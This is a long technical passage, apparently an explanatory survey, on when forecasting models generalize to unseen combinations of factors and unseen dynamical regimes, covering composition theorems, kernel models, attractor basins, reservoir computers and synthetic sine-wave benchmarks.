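Each component function φ_k processes one factor, and the composition function C puts the results together. The model has to learn the φ's but has the correct C built in. Their theorem states that a model which matches the true rule perfectly on the training distribution also matches it on the test distribution, under four conditions:

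- The functions are smooth enough (differentiable, for example).
- Every value of each factor in the test also occurs in training.
- The training data have "sufficient support", meaning that they vary enough to reveal the full output of each component.
- The model's components agree with the true ones at one starting point. The proof needs this, but the experiments worked without it.

The third condition matters when C can hide part of a component. In the paper's example, C draws one small shape, called a sprite, in front of another. The model can learn what the rear sprite looks like only if each of that sprite's pixels appears uncovered at least once in training. A price cap can hide information in the same way. If the regulator caps the electricity price at 110 euros, the only seen cell with high demand shows 110 instead of 130, and a forecaster that accounts for the cap can only place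 the price on the windy winter evening between 50 and 110. One more observation of high demand, on a day when the price stays below the cap, would be enough to determine the evening's price.

Wiedemer and colleagues tested the theorem by training networks to draw two sprites from their positions, shapes, sizes and colors. During training, one sprite varied while the other had only one or two configurations. They compared a network with C built in to an ordinary network of about the same size. The table shows R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average.

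| | Training combinations | All combinations |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary network** | 0.948 | −0.500 |
| **Network with C built in** | 0.957 | 0.951 |

When the researchers removed a range of positions from the training data, the second network failed in exactly that range. When they made the training data so uniform that parts of the rear sprite were always hidden, the network's R² over all combinations fell to 0.589. But another version of the network, which used a different formula for transparency, scored 0.979 despite violating the third condition, so the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

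Knowing C is the hardest requirement for a price forecaster to meet. An additive forecaster also assumes a particular C, which was wrong for the market with the 50 GW threshold. A hard threshold also breaks the smoothness condition, although a steep smooth curve could approximate the threshold.

### Rules with several steps

Another approach breaks the rule into small steps and checks whether each step's inputs appeared in training. Li (2025), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks*, uses it to state a condition meant to be necessary and sufficient for compositional generalization, and checks the proof by computer. The condition is that the model's steps mirror those of the true rule, and that its intermediate values distinguish everything that matters to later steps and nothing else.

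Li illustrates this with the function (x₁ ⊕ x₂) ⊕ x₃, where each input is 0 or 1 and ⊕ gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same. Training includes six of the eight possible inputs and leaves out 100 and 110. On the input 100, the first step receives 1 and 0, as it did for the training input 101, and returns 1. The second step then receives 1 and 0, as it did for the training input 010. But if the first step returned different values for "1 and 0" and "0 and 1", instead of 1 for both, the model could fit the training data just as well. On the input 100, the second step would then receive a pair it had not seen in training, and its output could be anything.

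A similar case arises in the electricity market. The history may contain windy winter evenings with a net load of 35 GW only when gas is cheap, but other days with the same net load when gas is expensive. A forecaster can then predict the electricity price on a windy winter evening with expensive gas if it first reduces demand and renewables to net load, and its prediction does not depend on how that net load arose.

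The condition doesn't cover the original windy winter evening, though, because whichever step first combines 70 GW of demand with 35 GW of renewables receives a pair that never occurred in training. The additive chain still gets the price right because it assumes addition. Li's proof of necessity assumes that each step must have received all its test inputs in training "or an equivalent condition holds", and an additive form has to count as equivalent. The necessity half of the theorem therefore adds little to what it assumes. The sufficiency half, which doesn't need this assumption, is more informative.

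*Learning by Analogy* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for image generation. A model trained without pictures of a peacock eating rice can still draw one if it has learned from pictures of chickens how a beak picks up rice, and from other pictures what a peacock's tail looks like. The model can learn each step from a different training example, and the inputs to a step can interact in any way. Steps with few inputs carry over most easily, because their inputs are more likely to have occurred together in training. This doesn't help in the market with the grid surcharge, because the surcharge depends directly on the one pair of levels missing from the training data.

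### What training finds

Most of these guarantees apply to models that have the right form built in, which an ordinary network does not. Dong and Ma prove that the training data then do little to constrain predictions elsewhere. For any test region clearly separate from the training data, they construct a small network whose output is zero on all the training data and arbitrarily large somewhere in that region. Adding it to a good forecaster would leave the training error unchanged but make the test predictions badly wrong.

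Gradient training doesn't pick such a network at random, so the trained network's predictions can be much better than this worst case. Dong and Ma tested this on data with an additive rule. A model of the form f + g had an error of 0.00100 in training conditions and 0.00118 on new combinations. A single network that took both inputs together had errors of 0.00105 and 0.01235. The single network was flexible enough to represent the additive rule but did not learn it in training.

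In *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024) explain part of this gap with kernel models. These models have a fixed internal representation and learn only the weights that turn it into a prediction. Under certain conditions, they approximate very wide networks. A kernel model's prediction is a weighted sum of the new input's similarities to the training examples. Lippl and Stachenfeld assume that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many factor levels they share. An unseen pair of levels can share one level with a training example but never both. The sum therefore splits into one part for each level, so the model's predictions for unseen pairs are always additive, even though it can fit any interaction in the training data. With three or more factors, the model can also use interactions between pairs of levels that occurred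 together in training.

A model that is always additive has an advantage if the true rule is additive, but it may still learn the wrong additive rule. Part of its representation responds to single levels and part to specific pairs. Gradient descent starting from zero finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, which usually uses both parts. The pair-specific part is useless for a new pair, so the prediction lacks that part's contribution. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorization leak.

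They calculate its size for a task in which the model adds two numbers. Training includes every pair in which at least one number comes from a chosen set of p numbers, and the numbers average zero both in this set and overall. The prediction for an unseen pair is then the correct sum multiplied by

m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

where S is the share of the representation that responds to each number on its own. Suppose the numbers run from −4 to 4, training includes only pairs that contain a zero, and S is 0.4, which leaves 0.2 for specific pairs. Then p is 1 and m is two thirds. For 3 + 4 the model predicts 4.67 instead of 7, although the training data determine an additive rule completely. With three fully covered numbers instead of one, m rises to 0.86. Additional copies of the same pairs don't change it.

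The same kind of model, fitted to the five seen electricity prices after subtracting their average of 70 euros, predicts 90 euros instead of 100 for high demand with medium renewables, and 50 instead of 40 for medium demand with high renewables. Its prediction of 70 euros for the windy winter evening is correct, but only because the correct price happens to equal the average.

Lippl and Stachenfeld found the same shrinkage in deep image networks trained to add the values assigned to two pictures. Training on more varied combinations mostly reduced it, as the formula predicts.

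They also found a case in which the training data favored a shortcut. Each input has two features, which each point to category 1 or 2, and a context that determines which feature gives the answer. Training left out all cases in which the first feature pointed to category 2 and the second to category 1. In the remaining cases, the context alone predicts the answer two thirds of the time, but in the missing ones that prediction is always wrong. Kernel models scored either 100 percent or 0 percent on the missing cases, depending on their representation. Deep networks did worse than chance, but they did better than chance when training left out fewer combinations.

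These limits need not apply to networks that change their internal representation during training. In *The Impact of Task Structure, Representational Geometry, and Learning Mechanism* (2024), Lippl and Stachenfeld show that such networks can learn to infer that A matches C from the facts that A matches B and B matches C. This rule is not additive, so the kernel models above cannot learn it.

The training procedure can matter even when the model has the right form. Simchowitz and colleagues could not guarantee that ordinary error minimization works in the worst case for their inner-product rules, but they designed a two-stage procedure that has a guarantee, given enough data.

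### Factors that the forecaster has to infer

In the additive table and in the theorem of Wiedemer and colleagues, the model receives the true value of each factor. A forecaster often has only a window of past data and must infer the factors from it. It learns to do this only from seen combinations, so the inference may also fail on unseen ones. The earlier forecaster that receives only past prices would mistake the windy winter evening for a medium-medium day, so even a perfect pricing rule would be given the wrong inputs.

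In a linearly factored representation, the vector for an image is the sum of one vector for each factor value, such as "red" plus "square". Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, prove that with such a representation, two training combinations per value are enough to recognize both factors in every unseen combination. With ten colors and ten shapes, 20 of the 100 combinations would be enough. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a network will learn such a representation, and in their experiments this happened only when the training combinations were highly diverse.

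Seeing each level in two combinations is not always enough to predict an additive price. In a 4 by 4 table, the seen cells can form two 2 by 2 blocks that share no level. Every level then occurs twice, but the prices outside the blocks remain undetermined. The five-cell staircase determines the whole table, even though high demand and high renewables each occur only once.

Kong and colleagues give conditions under which a model can recover hidden factors and the connections between them. One condition is that the observed data determine the factors, which isn't true of past prices when two different market conditions produce the same prices. Their models also learn from text that describes each image, and a series of past prices usually has no such descriptions.

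A forecaster that receives demand and renewable supply as inputs does not have to infer them from prices. It still needs forecasts of both for the next day, and it has to infer anything else that affects the price, such as an unannounced power station outage.

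## Why long-run behavior is harder to generalize than the next step

A forecaster can predict tomorrow's electricity price from known inputs in one step. Forecasts of the weather, an ecosystem or a swinging pendulum often have to extend much further ahead. Each of these is a dynamical system, in which a fixed rule turns the state at one moment into the state at the next. A forecaster that has learned this rule for one short step can predict further ahead by rollout, using each prediction as the next input. To be right in the long run, it must reproduce where the system eventually settles, even from starting points unlike those in training.

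A system with one variable is enough to show the difficulty:

dx/dt = x − x³

At x = 0.5, x changes at a rate of 0.375, so it rises. At x = 2, the rate is −6, so x falls. The rate is zero at −1, 0 and 1. A small push away from 0 grows, while a small push away from 1 or −1 dies out. Every positive starting value therefore leads to 1, and every negative one leads to −1.

The set of all possible states is called the state space, which here is the number line. An attractor is a set of states that the system approaches from all nearby starts, and its basin of attraction is the set of all starts that lead to it. In this example, the attractors are the points 1 and −1, and their basins are the positive and the negative numbers. Attractors can also be closed loops, called limit cycles, or the intricate shapes of chaotic systems, on which the state keeps moving but never repeats. A system with several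 attractors, like this one, is called multistable. Here, nothing that starts above 0 ever goes below it, so data from the positive side never show the attractor at −1, however long the recording.

### How errors grow in a rollout

Two copies of this system that start at 0.01 and −0.01 are only 0.022 apart after 0.1 time units. After 6 time units, they are at 0.97 and −0.97. An error of 0.02 near the basin boundary barely affects a next-step score, but it can determine where the rollout ends.

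In a chaotic system, nearby trajectories separate all along the attractor. The average rate of separation is the largest Lyapunov exponent, λ, and a small initial error δ₀ grows roughly as

δ(t) ≈ δ₀ e^(λt)

until it is about as large as the attractor. If λ is 1, an error of 0.001 grows to 1 in 6.9 time units. Measuring the starting state ten times more precisely adds only 2.3 time units. Durstewitz, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, simulated Lorenz-63, a standard three-variable model of air convection, several times from the same start. With 1 percent noise the runs soon diverged. With 10 percent noise, prediction became hopeless after one Lyapunov time, which is 1/λ.

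A forecaster can also have a low short-horizon error when its rule is completely wrong. Suppose it predicts the system dx/dt = x − x³ in steps of 0.01 time units by repeating the last value. While x is between 0 and 1, its next-step error never exceeds 0.004. But in a rollout that starts at 0.1, it predicts 0.1 forever, while the true system approaches 1. Halving the time step would halve the next-step error without improving the rollout.

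At long horizons, mean squared error can penalize a model that has learned the right rule. Once a chaotic rollout has fully diverged from the real trajectory, even a perfect model's predictions are unrelated to the actual values, so its expected squared error is twice the variance of the series. Always predicting the series average would halve that error.

### Measures of long-run behavior

Researchers who want to know whether a model has the right dynamics therefore compare the statistics of long trajectories. One measure of attractor geometry, D_stsp, divides the state space into cells and compares how much time the real system (pᵢ) and the model (qᵢ) spend in each:

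D_stsp = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

D_stsp is zero when the model spends the same share of its time in each region as the real system does. If the real system spends half its time in each of two regions and the model splits its time 90 to 10, D_stsp is 0.51.

This measure ignores the order in which the system visits the cells. A second one, D_H, compares power spectra, which show how much of the variation occurs at each frequency. If aₖ and bₖ are the shares at frequency k, then

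D_H = √(1 − Σ √(aₖbₖ))

which is 0 for identical spectra and 1 for spectra with no frequency in common. A model that follows the right path at twice the right speed would do well on D_stsp and badly on D_H.

The largest Lyapunov exponent also helps distinguish types of long-run behavior, since it is negative for a resting point, zero for a limit cycle and positive for chaos. The attractor's fractal dimension measures how fully the attractor fills the space around it. All of these measures require long trajectories, usually 1,000 to 10,000 steps or more, with the initial approach to the attractor removed.

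Durstewitz and colleagues used D_stsp and D_H to score 10,000-step rollouts on data that included energy use, weather, traffic and brain activity. Standard forecasters, including PatchTST and the foundation models Chronos-2 and TiRex, typically diverged, went flat or fell into a simple cycle. Models trained to reconstruct dynamics, including the pretrained model DynaMix, preserved the long-run statistics much better and on some datasets also had lower short-term error. Durstewitz and colleagues develop dynamics-reconstruction models themselves, and the standard forecasters were not designed for rollouts of this length.

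They think that the training method may matter far more than the architecture. In one method, generalized teacher forcing, the model runs forward during training, but at every step its state is a mix of its own prediction and the state inferred from the data:

mixed state = (1 − α) × model's state + α × state from data

If α is 1, the model's errors during training never carry over into its later predictions. If α is 0, they carry over fully, and in a chaotic system they grow so quickly that training becomes unstable. A value in between lets errors carry over partially while keeping the predictions near the real trajectory.

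One objection is that most of the theory deals with small, noise-free systems whose variables are all observed. For many real series, outside events may matter more than the series' own past. Durstewitz and colleagues reply that their models can also take outside inputs and have worked on noisy, partly observed data.

### What data from one basin can determine

Accurate long-run statistics in one basin do not show that a forecaster is accurate in the others. Suppose a forecaster is given the exact rates of the example system at x = 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, which are 0.375, 0, −1.875 and −6. If it is restricted to cubics, these four values determine the coefficients and give x − x³. The forecaster then predicts the attractor at −1 without any data from below 0. A flexible network could instead learn x − x³ above 0 and x − x³/4 below it. The two pieces join smoothly and fit all the positive data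 perfectly, but the second attractor is now at −2.

The forecaster must be strictly limited to cubics. If it may also use x⁴, its rule can be within 0.005 of the true rule everywhere between 0.5 and 2 and still be off by 1.8 at −1. That rule has no attractor below 0, and every negative starting value leads to 1.

Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, built a general theory of this problem, in which each basin is a separate domain. They define two errors, both of which cover starting points across the whole region of interest:

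- The statistical error compares how the true and the predicted trajectory distribute their time over the state space. It uses the Wasserstein distance, which is how far one distribution has to move, on average, to become the other. A forecaster that sends a negative start to 1 instead of −1 eventually has all its time 2 units from where it should be.
- The topological error is the share of starting points with the wrong long-run behavior. To count as right, a prediction needs Lyapunov exponents with the correct signs, a largest exponent close to the true one and an attractor in nearly the right place.

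If a model misses an attractor, both errors are proportional to the size of that attractor's basin. For example, with starting points spread evenly from −2 to 2, a model that misses the attractor at −1 has a topological error of 0.5.

Göring and colleagues call a problem strictly learnable if every model in the chosen class that has zero error on the training basins also has zero error on the unseen ones. Their two main theorems show that strict learnability holds for one class of models but not for another.

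The first class contains rules that are weighted sums of functions from a fixed library, such as 1, x, x² and x³. If the library includes all the right terms, one trajectory from one basin is enough, as long as no combination of the library functions is zero along the whole trajectory. A trajectory that moves from 0.5 toward 1 qualifies, because a cubic has at most three zeros. If the trajectory rests at 1, the condition fails because x − 1 is zero there, so adding any multiple of it to the rule leaves the fit unchanged. In two variables, an orbit around the unit circle also fails, because x² + y² − 1 is zero all the way around.

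The second class contains every rule with a continuous first derivative, as an approximation of what a large enough network can represent. The theorem assumes that the true system is multistable and that trajectories starting in some regions of the unseen part never reach certain others. Under these assumptions the problem is not strictly learnable, because infinitely many rules have no error on the training basins but an error above some fixed level elsewhere.

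The proof constructs these rules by replacing the true rule in a small patch of the unseen basin, away from the attractor. The replacement has its own resting point and blends smoothly into the true rule at the patch's edges. In the example, a patch around −0.5 could trap trajectories on their way to −1, and no data from the positive side would reveal it.

Like Dong and Ma's construction for ordinary prediction, this result proves that bad solutions exist, but not that training will produce one. The claim that networks usually fail in practice is based on experiments.

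### Networks trained on one basin

Göring and colleagues mainly used the Duffing system, which resembles a ball rolling with friction between two valleys. With position x and velocity y, its rule is

dx/dt = y

dy/dt = −y/2 + x − x³/10

In one test system, a ball comes to rest at x = 3.16 or x = −3.16, and each resting point has a basin, the set of starting states that lead to it. A recurrent network, a neural ODE (a network that learns the rates of change) and a reservoir computer were each trained 50 times on four trajectories from one basin. All three matched the training trajectories but failed to generalize to the other basin. The models learned both basins well when the training data covered both. Giving the recurrent network more data from a single basin made no difference. The results were similar for a system with two chaotic attractors.

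In another experiment, 20 recurrent networks that already handled both valleys were each retrained 20 times on data from just one. The error in the other valley rose about 20-fold, while the error in the training valley stayed about the same. The networks could represent the full system and started from a good solution, but training on one valley led them away from it.

Part of the reason may be a simplicity bias. An untrained recurrent network with the usual small random weights has a single attractor, a resting point. Larger initial weights produced more attractors but made the networks almost impossible to train.

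Few earlier studies could have revealed the problem. Göring and colleagues surveyed 59 papers on reconstructing dynamical systems and counted only three uses of multistable benchmarks.

### Reservoir computers that found unseen basins

Norton, Zhang and Girvan (2025), in *Learning Beyond Experience*, report the opposite result for reservoir computers. A reservoir computer is a recurrent network with random internal connections that never change. Training only sets the output weights W, which turn the internal state r into a prediction of the observed values u. It does so by minimizing

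average of ‖Wr − u‖² + α‖W‖²

where the second term penalizes large weights.

For the Duffing system, the researchers fitted one set of output weights to 10 short trajectories, all from the left basin. Using many short trajectories gave the reservoir more data on how the system approaches its attractor. To start a forecast, they fed in the first 10 true observations and then let the reservoir run on its own. They measured success as the share of test starts from which the rollout reached the correct attractor.

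When the training trajectories started with positions and velocities between −10 and 10, the reservoir found the unseen attractor and was accurate except near the basin boundary. It did about as well as reservoirs trained on both basins. When the range was only −4 to 4, it missed the unseen attractor and predicted a false one near x = 1.11.

The second system was a magnetic pendulum, an iron bob that swings above three magnets and comes to rest over one of them. Its basins, the sets of starting states that lead to each magnet, are so finely interwoven that a tiny push can change where the bob stops. A larger reservoir, trained on 100 trajectories from one basin and given 100 observations per forecast, chose the right magnet 67 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for guessing the nearest magnet. Only 9 of 90,000 rollouts ended at a false attractor. In many settings, reservoirs trained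 on all three basins did no better, which suggests that much of the remaining error comes from how hard the pendulum is to predict.

These results are consistent with the theorem, which allows a training method to pick a good rule from the many that fit. Norton and colleagues agree that some bias must guide the choice. They suggest that this bias is the regression's preference for small weights, but they did not test this.

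Another possible bias is symmetry. The two Duffing valleys are mirror images, so a model that treated left and right alike would generalize from one to the other. But the reservoir's random bias terms break this symmetry. On the pendulum, the reservoir was also less accurate in the unseen basins, and in one of them it predicted a small endless loop instead of rest, so it was not simply copying the basin it was trained on.

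The layout of the training data probably matters as well. A Duffing trajectory that starts far out has enough energy to swing through both valleys several times before friction traps it on the left. The training data therefore include positions on both sides, but no slow motion inside the right valley, because a ball at x = 3.16 needs a speed of more than 2.2 to get out again. The data do include those positions and those speeds separately, and they surround the missing combinations. The formula for dy/dt is also one function of x plus one function of y, which makes it easier to carry over to new combinations. In the one-variable example, by contrast, no trajectory crosses 0, so finding the attractor at −1 requires extrapolating to positions outside the training data. The Duffing result is not evidence that a reservoir could do that.

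Göring and colleagues had also tried a reservoir computer on the same Duffing equations, but with a different setup:

| | Göring and colleagues | Norton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Nodes** | 500 | 75 |
| **Training data** | 4 trajectories of 4,000 steps | 10 trajectories of 500 steps |
| **Penalty on large weights** | No | Yes |
| **True observations before each forecast** | 1 | 10 |
| **Generalized to the unseen basin** | No | Yes, if training starts were widely spread |

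In trajectories of 4,000 steps, the ball spends most of its time almost motionless, so the longer recordings add little information about other parts of the state space. Neither study shows which difference determines the outcome, but the failure with narrowly spread starting points suggests that coverage of the state space is important.

### Nearly correct terms

Zhang and Cornelius (2022), in *Catch-22s of Reservoir Computing*, had earlier trained a standard reservoir on a single trajectory of the same magnetic pendulum and tested whether it could reproduce that trajectory. In their main example, it succeeded only after receiving about 6 time units of true observations. By then one magnet had nearly captured the bob, so there was little left to predict. The reservoirs of Norton and colleagues received only 2 time units of observations. They had trained on many more trajectories but were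 still wrong a third of the time.

Zhang and Cornelius then turned to next-generation reservoir computing, which replaces the random network with a list of functions chosen in advance:

x(t+1) = x(t) + W g(t)

Here g(t) contains the values of those functions for the current and recent states, and training adjusts only the weights W. When the functions included the exact formula for the pull of the magnets, the model reproduced the intricate basins, even with training data as sparse as a single trajectory. When the formula was off by about 1 percent, the model's predictions were barely better than random guesses.

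This fits the first theorem of Göring and colleagues, which guarantees success when the library has the right terms but not when they are only nearly right. A hand-picked library can do worse than random features. On this pendulum, a reservoir with no knowledge of the magnets beat guessing the nearest magnet, while a model with a slightly wrong formula for the magnets did not clearly beat chance. The two studies used different training data, so this is not a direct comparison.

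### Attractors that appear and disappear

The attractors themselves can change when conditions do. Suppose a constant push h acts on the example system:

dx/dt = x − x³ + h

As h rises from 0 to 0.3, the left attractor moves from −1 to −0.79. When h passes 0.385, the left attractor vanishes and the system jumps to 1.16. A change in the number or type of attractors is called a bifurcation, and a sudden jump like this one is a tipping point. A forecaster that extends the earlier drift would miss the jump and predict about −0.7 at h = 0.4.

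Trede, Doll and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, call prediction beyond the observed regimes "essentially unresolved", but they report progress under certain assumptions. They studied models that share most of their structure across regimes and give each regime a feature l, which shifts the weights θ:

θ = θ_c + l θ_v

Here θ_c and θ_v are the same for all regimes. After training, l often follows the real control parameter (h in the example), so extending l beyond its training range gives a forecast for a new regime.

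Trede and colleagues identified three reasons why such forecasts fail. One is that l can change every weight, while a real control parameter usually affects only a few terms of the equations. The unneeded changes may do no harm within the training range, but they grow in proportion to l outside it. A penalty on θ_v reduces them. Another reason is that a single feature ties the location of a resting point to how fast the system returns to it. These can vary separately in real systems, so the researchers used one feature for each.

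The third problem affects only models that predict in discrete time steps, such as recurrent networks. Even when a control parameter l enters the equations linearly, its effect over a whole time step is nonlinear, so weights that vary linearly with l cannot match it far beyond the training range. The researchers derived a formula that estimates how far l can be extended before the error exceeds a chosen tolerance, but they did not remove the error.

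Neural ODEs trained on Lorenz-63 in a range where the system always comes to rest were similarly accurate within that range with and without the penalty. Beyond it, the models without the penalty failed at the onset of chaos, while those with it reproduced the dynamics well past that point. In a second test, models with split features learned from the resting states of the Selkov system, a standard oscillator model, and correctly predicted where its oscillations begin and end.

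The method assumes that the control parameter enters the equations linearly, or at least through a single function such as a square root. The penalty assumes that the parameter affects only a few terms. Trede and colleagues acknowledge that other systems may not meet these conditions.

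## Tests built from artificial signals

Researchers can generate artificial data with any combination of factors, whereas they can't produce a windy winter evening on demand to test a price forecaster. Because they write the rule that generates the data, they also know which combinations appeared in training and how accurate a perfect forecast would be.

### How to build a benchmark

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether forecasters can handle new pairings of a fast cycle and a slow one. The work takes six steps:

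1. Choose the factors and their levels. Here the fast cycle lasts 4, 6 or 12 time steps and the slow one lasts 24, 36 or 60, which gives nine combinations.
2. Write the generator, the program that turns factor values into a series. This one adds two sine waves of amplitude 1 with random starting points, plus noise with variance 0.01.
3. Decide which combinations to withhold. Each period has to stay in training in some other pairing, or the test becomes one of extrapolation. Withholding 4 with 60, 6 with 24 and 12 with 36 leaves every period in two training combinations.
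4. Train the forecaster on series from the other six combinations.
5. Score it on new series from all nine, with fresh starting points and noise.
6. Compare the scores with a reference forecast that knows the generator. The reference misses only the noise, so its mean squared error is 0.01.

Suppose the forecaster has an error of 0.02 on the six seen combinations and 0.51 on the three withheld ones. These errors exceed the reference by 0.01 and 0.50. A sine wave of amplitude 1 has a variance of 0.5, so a forecaster that continued one wave perfectly and ignored the other would also have an excess of 0.50. A flat forecast of zero would have an error of 1.01.

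Training the same model on all nine combinations is also a useful check. If it still does badly on the three that were held out, the cause is their difficulty and not their absence from training.

Historical data offer much less control. *SynTSBench* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of city traffic, which mixes daily commuting, weekend and seasonal patterns. These patterns also affect each other, so a better score does not show which of them a model has learned. The lowest achievable error on such data is also unknown, so it is hard to tell whether a high error comes from a weak forecaster or an unpredictable series. But the rule behind an artificial benchmark may be simpler than any real one.

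### From single waves to sums

Potosnak and colleagues tested whether forecasters trained on single waves can forecast sums of waves. Their synthetic test set has 100 series, each the sum of two sine or cosine waves with random amplitudes (from 1 to 32) and frequencies (from 3 to 32). They trained one version of each model on only the 200 separate waves and another on earlier stretches of the sums. Both versions then forecast the last 192 steps of each sum from a window of 256 past values.

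They repeated this with five real datasets, covering electricity use, transformer temperatures, solar power, climate and road traffic. From each dataset they kept 100 stretches with stable and strongly repeating patterns. They used a Fourier transform to split each series into waves, trained on the strongest waves and tested on the original series.

The 16 architectures were two linear models (DLinear and NLinear), four built from plain feedforward layers (MLP, N-BEATS, N-HiTS and TSMixer), a recurrent network (LSTM), two convolutional networks (TCN and TimesNet) and seven transformers. One of the transformers used the design of T5, a language model. The table shows mean absolute errors averaged over three random seeds.

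| | Synthetic, trained on single waves | Synthetic, trained on sums | Electricity use, trained on single waves | Electricity use, trained on the real series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **T5** | 7.177 | 2.480 | 0.239 | 0.103 |
| **MLP** | 8.647 | 2.475 | 0.283 | 0.106 |
| **N-BEATS** | 8.907 | 1.383 | 0.294 | 0.103 |
| **N-HiTS** | 8.924 | 1.106 | 0.295 | 0.101 |
| **TimesNet** | 9.788 | 2.451 | 0.518 | 0.104 |
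| **PatchTST** | 10.696 | 6.959 | 0.482 | 0.122 |
| **TCN** | 11.478 | 3.833 | 0.837 | 0.106 |
| **Plain transformer** | 12.279 | 4.935 | 0.919 | 0.106 |
| **DLinear** | 12.991 | 12.460 | 0.820 | 0.103 |
| **NLinear** | 13.287 | 13.056 | 0.801 | 0.104 |
| **LSTM** | 13.410 | 4.238 | 0.835 | 0.110 |
| **Informer** | 14.353 | 10.144 | 0.787 | 0.128 |
| **TSMixer** | 14.466 | 15.090 | 0.799 | 0.129 |
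| **TFT** | 14.531 | 9.745 | 0.445 | 0.115 |
| **Autoformer** | 15.301 | 15.018 | 0.795 | 0.137 |
| **iTransformer** | 15.478 | 15.203 | 0.829 | 0.157 |

If the amplitudes are spread evenly over their range, a flat forecast of zero has a mean absolute error of roughly 15. A forecast that continues the larger wave of each pair perfectly and ignores the smaller one has an error of roughly 7. The best model trained on single waves did about as well as this one-wave forecast, and several others barely beat the flat forecast. Autoformer and iTransformer did not beat the flat forecast even when they trained on the sums.

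On electricity use, in-distribution error barely predicts which models can recombine waves. Fourteen of the 16 models had errors between 0.10 and 0.13 when trained on the real series, but between 0.24 and 0.92 when trained on single waves. DLinear tied with T5 after training on the real series, but its error was more than three times T5's after training on single waves.

After training on single waves, T5 had the lowest error on five of the six datasets, and N-HiTS had the lowest on the sixth, transformer temperatures. For T5 and PatchTST, the table uses the best result from several patch lengths (a patch is a block of consecutive values that the model reads as one input), which gives them a slight advantage. At its default patch length, T5's error on the synthetic sums was 7.644, which would still have been the lowest.

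Potosnak and colleagues also compared each model's error with the errors of partial reconstructions of a series, built from its strongest wave, its strongest two, and so on up to 100. They counted how many reconstructions each model beat and took an average of at least two as a sign of minimal compositional ability. Only seven of the 16 models passed: T5, N-BEATS, N-HiTS, MLP, PatchTST, TFT and TimesNet. T5 beat an average of 12.2 reconstructions after training on single waves and 64.3 after training on the series themselves.

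Only part of the gap between the two conditions comes from the new combination of waves. The models trained on sums had already seen earlier parts of the exact series they had to forecast, while the others had never seen any two waves added together. A third condition, with models trained on sums of other pairs, would separate these effects.

### Why the rule for two waves is not the sum of two rules

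A single sine wave follows a very short forecasting rule:

y(t+1) = 2c·y(t) − y(t−1)

The next value of a sine wave is 2c·y(t) − y(t−1), where c = cos(ω) and ω is the wave's frequency, measured as the angle it advances in each step. This rule comes from the identity sin(x + ω) + sin(x − ω) = 2 cos(ω) sin(x), and it holds for any amplitude and starting point. For a wave that repeats every 6 steps, c is 0.5 and the next value is y(t) − y(t−1). For one that repeats every 4 steps, c is 0 and the next value is −y(t−1).

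For the sum of two waves, the rule has to cancel both at once. Define

e(t) = y(t) − 2c₁y(t−1) + y(t−2)

The first wave contributes nothing to e, because it follows its own rule exactly. What is left is a wave with the second frequency, so e(t+1) = 2c₂e(t) − e(t−1). Writing out the e's gives

y(t+1) = 2(c₁ + c₂)y(t) − (2 + 4c₁c₂)y(t−1) + 2(c₁ + c₂)y(t−2) − y(t−3)

This rule uses the previous four values instead of two and contains the product c₁c₂, so adding or averaging the two short rules does not produce it. For example, adding a wave with period 6 (0, 1, 1, 0, −1, −1) to one with period 4 (0, 2, 0, −2) gives the series 0, 3, 1, −2, −1, 1, followed by 0. The four-term rule correctly predicts 1 + 2 − 2 − 1 = 0, while the rule for period 6 predicts 2 and the rule for period 4 predicts 1.

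A forecaster trained on single waves can fit them in at least two ways. One is to work out c from the last three values, as (y(t) + y(t−2)) / (2y(t−1)), and then apply the short rule. This works for nearly any single wave but fails on sums of waves. In the example, this method gives c = 0.5 and a prediction of 2.

The forecaster can also use one linear formula, with fixed weights, that correctly predicts every training wave. The four-term rule for periods 4 and 6 is such a formula. A linear forecast of a sum is the sum of the forecasts of its parts, so the formula also predicts sums of the training waves exactly. You can't tell from single waves which of the two methods a forecaster has learned, because both fit them.

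Each additional frequency adds two past values to the linear formula. The formula is easy to learn for a few fixed frequencies. Tan and colleagues trained models on one fixed sum of ten sine waves and tested them on its continuation. DLinear had a mean squared error of 0.00000000024, while Autoformer's was 0.77. DLinear needed only 20 of the 96 values in its window. The test was in-distribution because the combination of waves never changed.

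The waves in the study of single waves and sums are much harder for a linear model. If their frequencies are whole numbers of cycles per series, there are 30 frequencies, and the shortest exact formula uses 60 past values. Because the waves change so little from one step to the next, some of the formula's weights would be around 10¹⁷, and the weighted values would have to cancel almost perfectly. DLinear's error of 12.46 after training on the sums shows that it did not learn such a formula.

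Linear models do better when the parts are easier to tell apart. Potosnak, Challu and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Reasoning in Deep Time Series Forecasting*, trained models on 30 straight-line trends and 30 sine waves, then tested them on all 900 pairings. They combined each pair by addition, subtraction or multiplication:

| Mean absolute error | Trend plus wave | Wave minus trend | Wave times trend |
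|---|---|---|---|
| **DLinear** | 0.689 | 0.935 | 10.522 |
| **N-HiTS** | 1.427 | 2.360 | 2.065 |
| **PatchTST** | 1.717 | 2.168 | 3.497 |

DLinear separates a trend from a cycle with a moving average, forecasts each part with a linear formula and adds the results. It did best when the true rule was also a sum or difference, and badly when the rule was a product. This fits the theory that a forecaster can predict unseen combinations when its built-in way of combining factors matches the true rule.

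In that study, TFT had the second-lowest average error for trend plus wave, 1.024, even though its example forecast was a straight line that failed to reproduce the wave.

### Size and input format

The later study also varied the T5 model one design choice at a time. Larger models did better on the synthetic sums when they trained on sums, with error falling from 2.63 for the smallest of four sizes to 2.08 for the largest. When they trained on single waves, larger models did worse on the sums, and error rose from 7.64 to 8.31. Smaller models also tended to rank higher across all six datasets after single-wave training. This trend needs confirmation because Potosnak and colleagues used a lenient significance level of 0.2 to check for overall differences.

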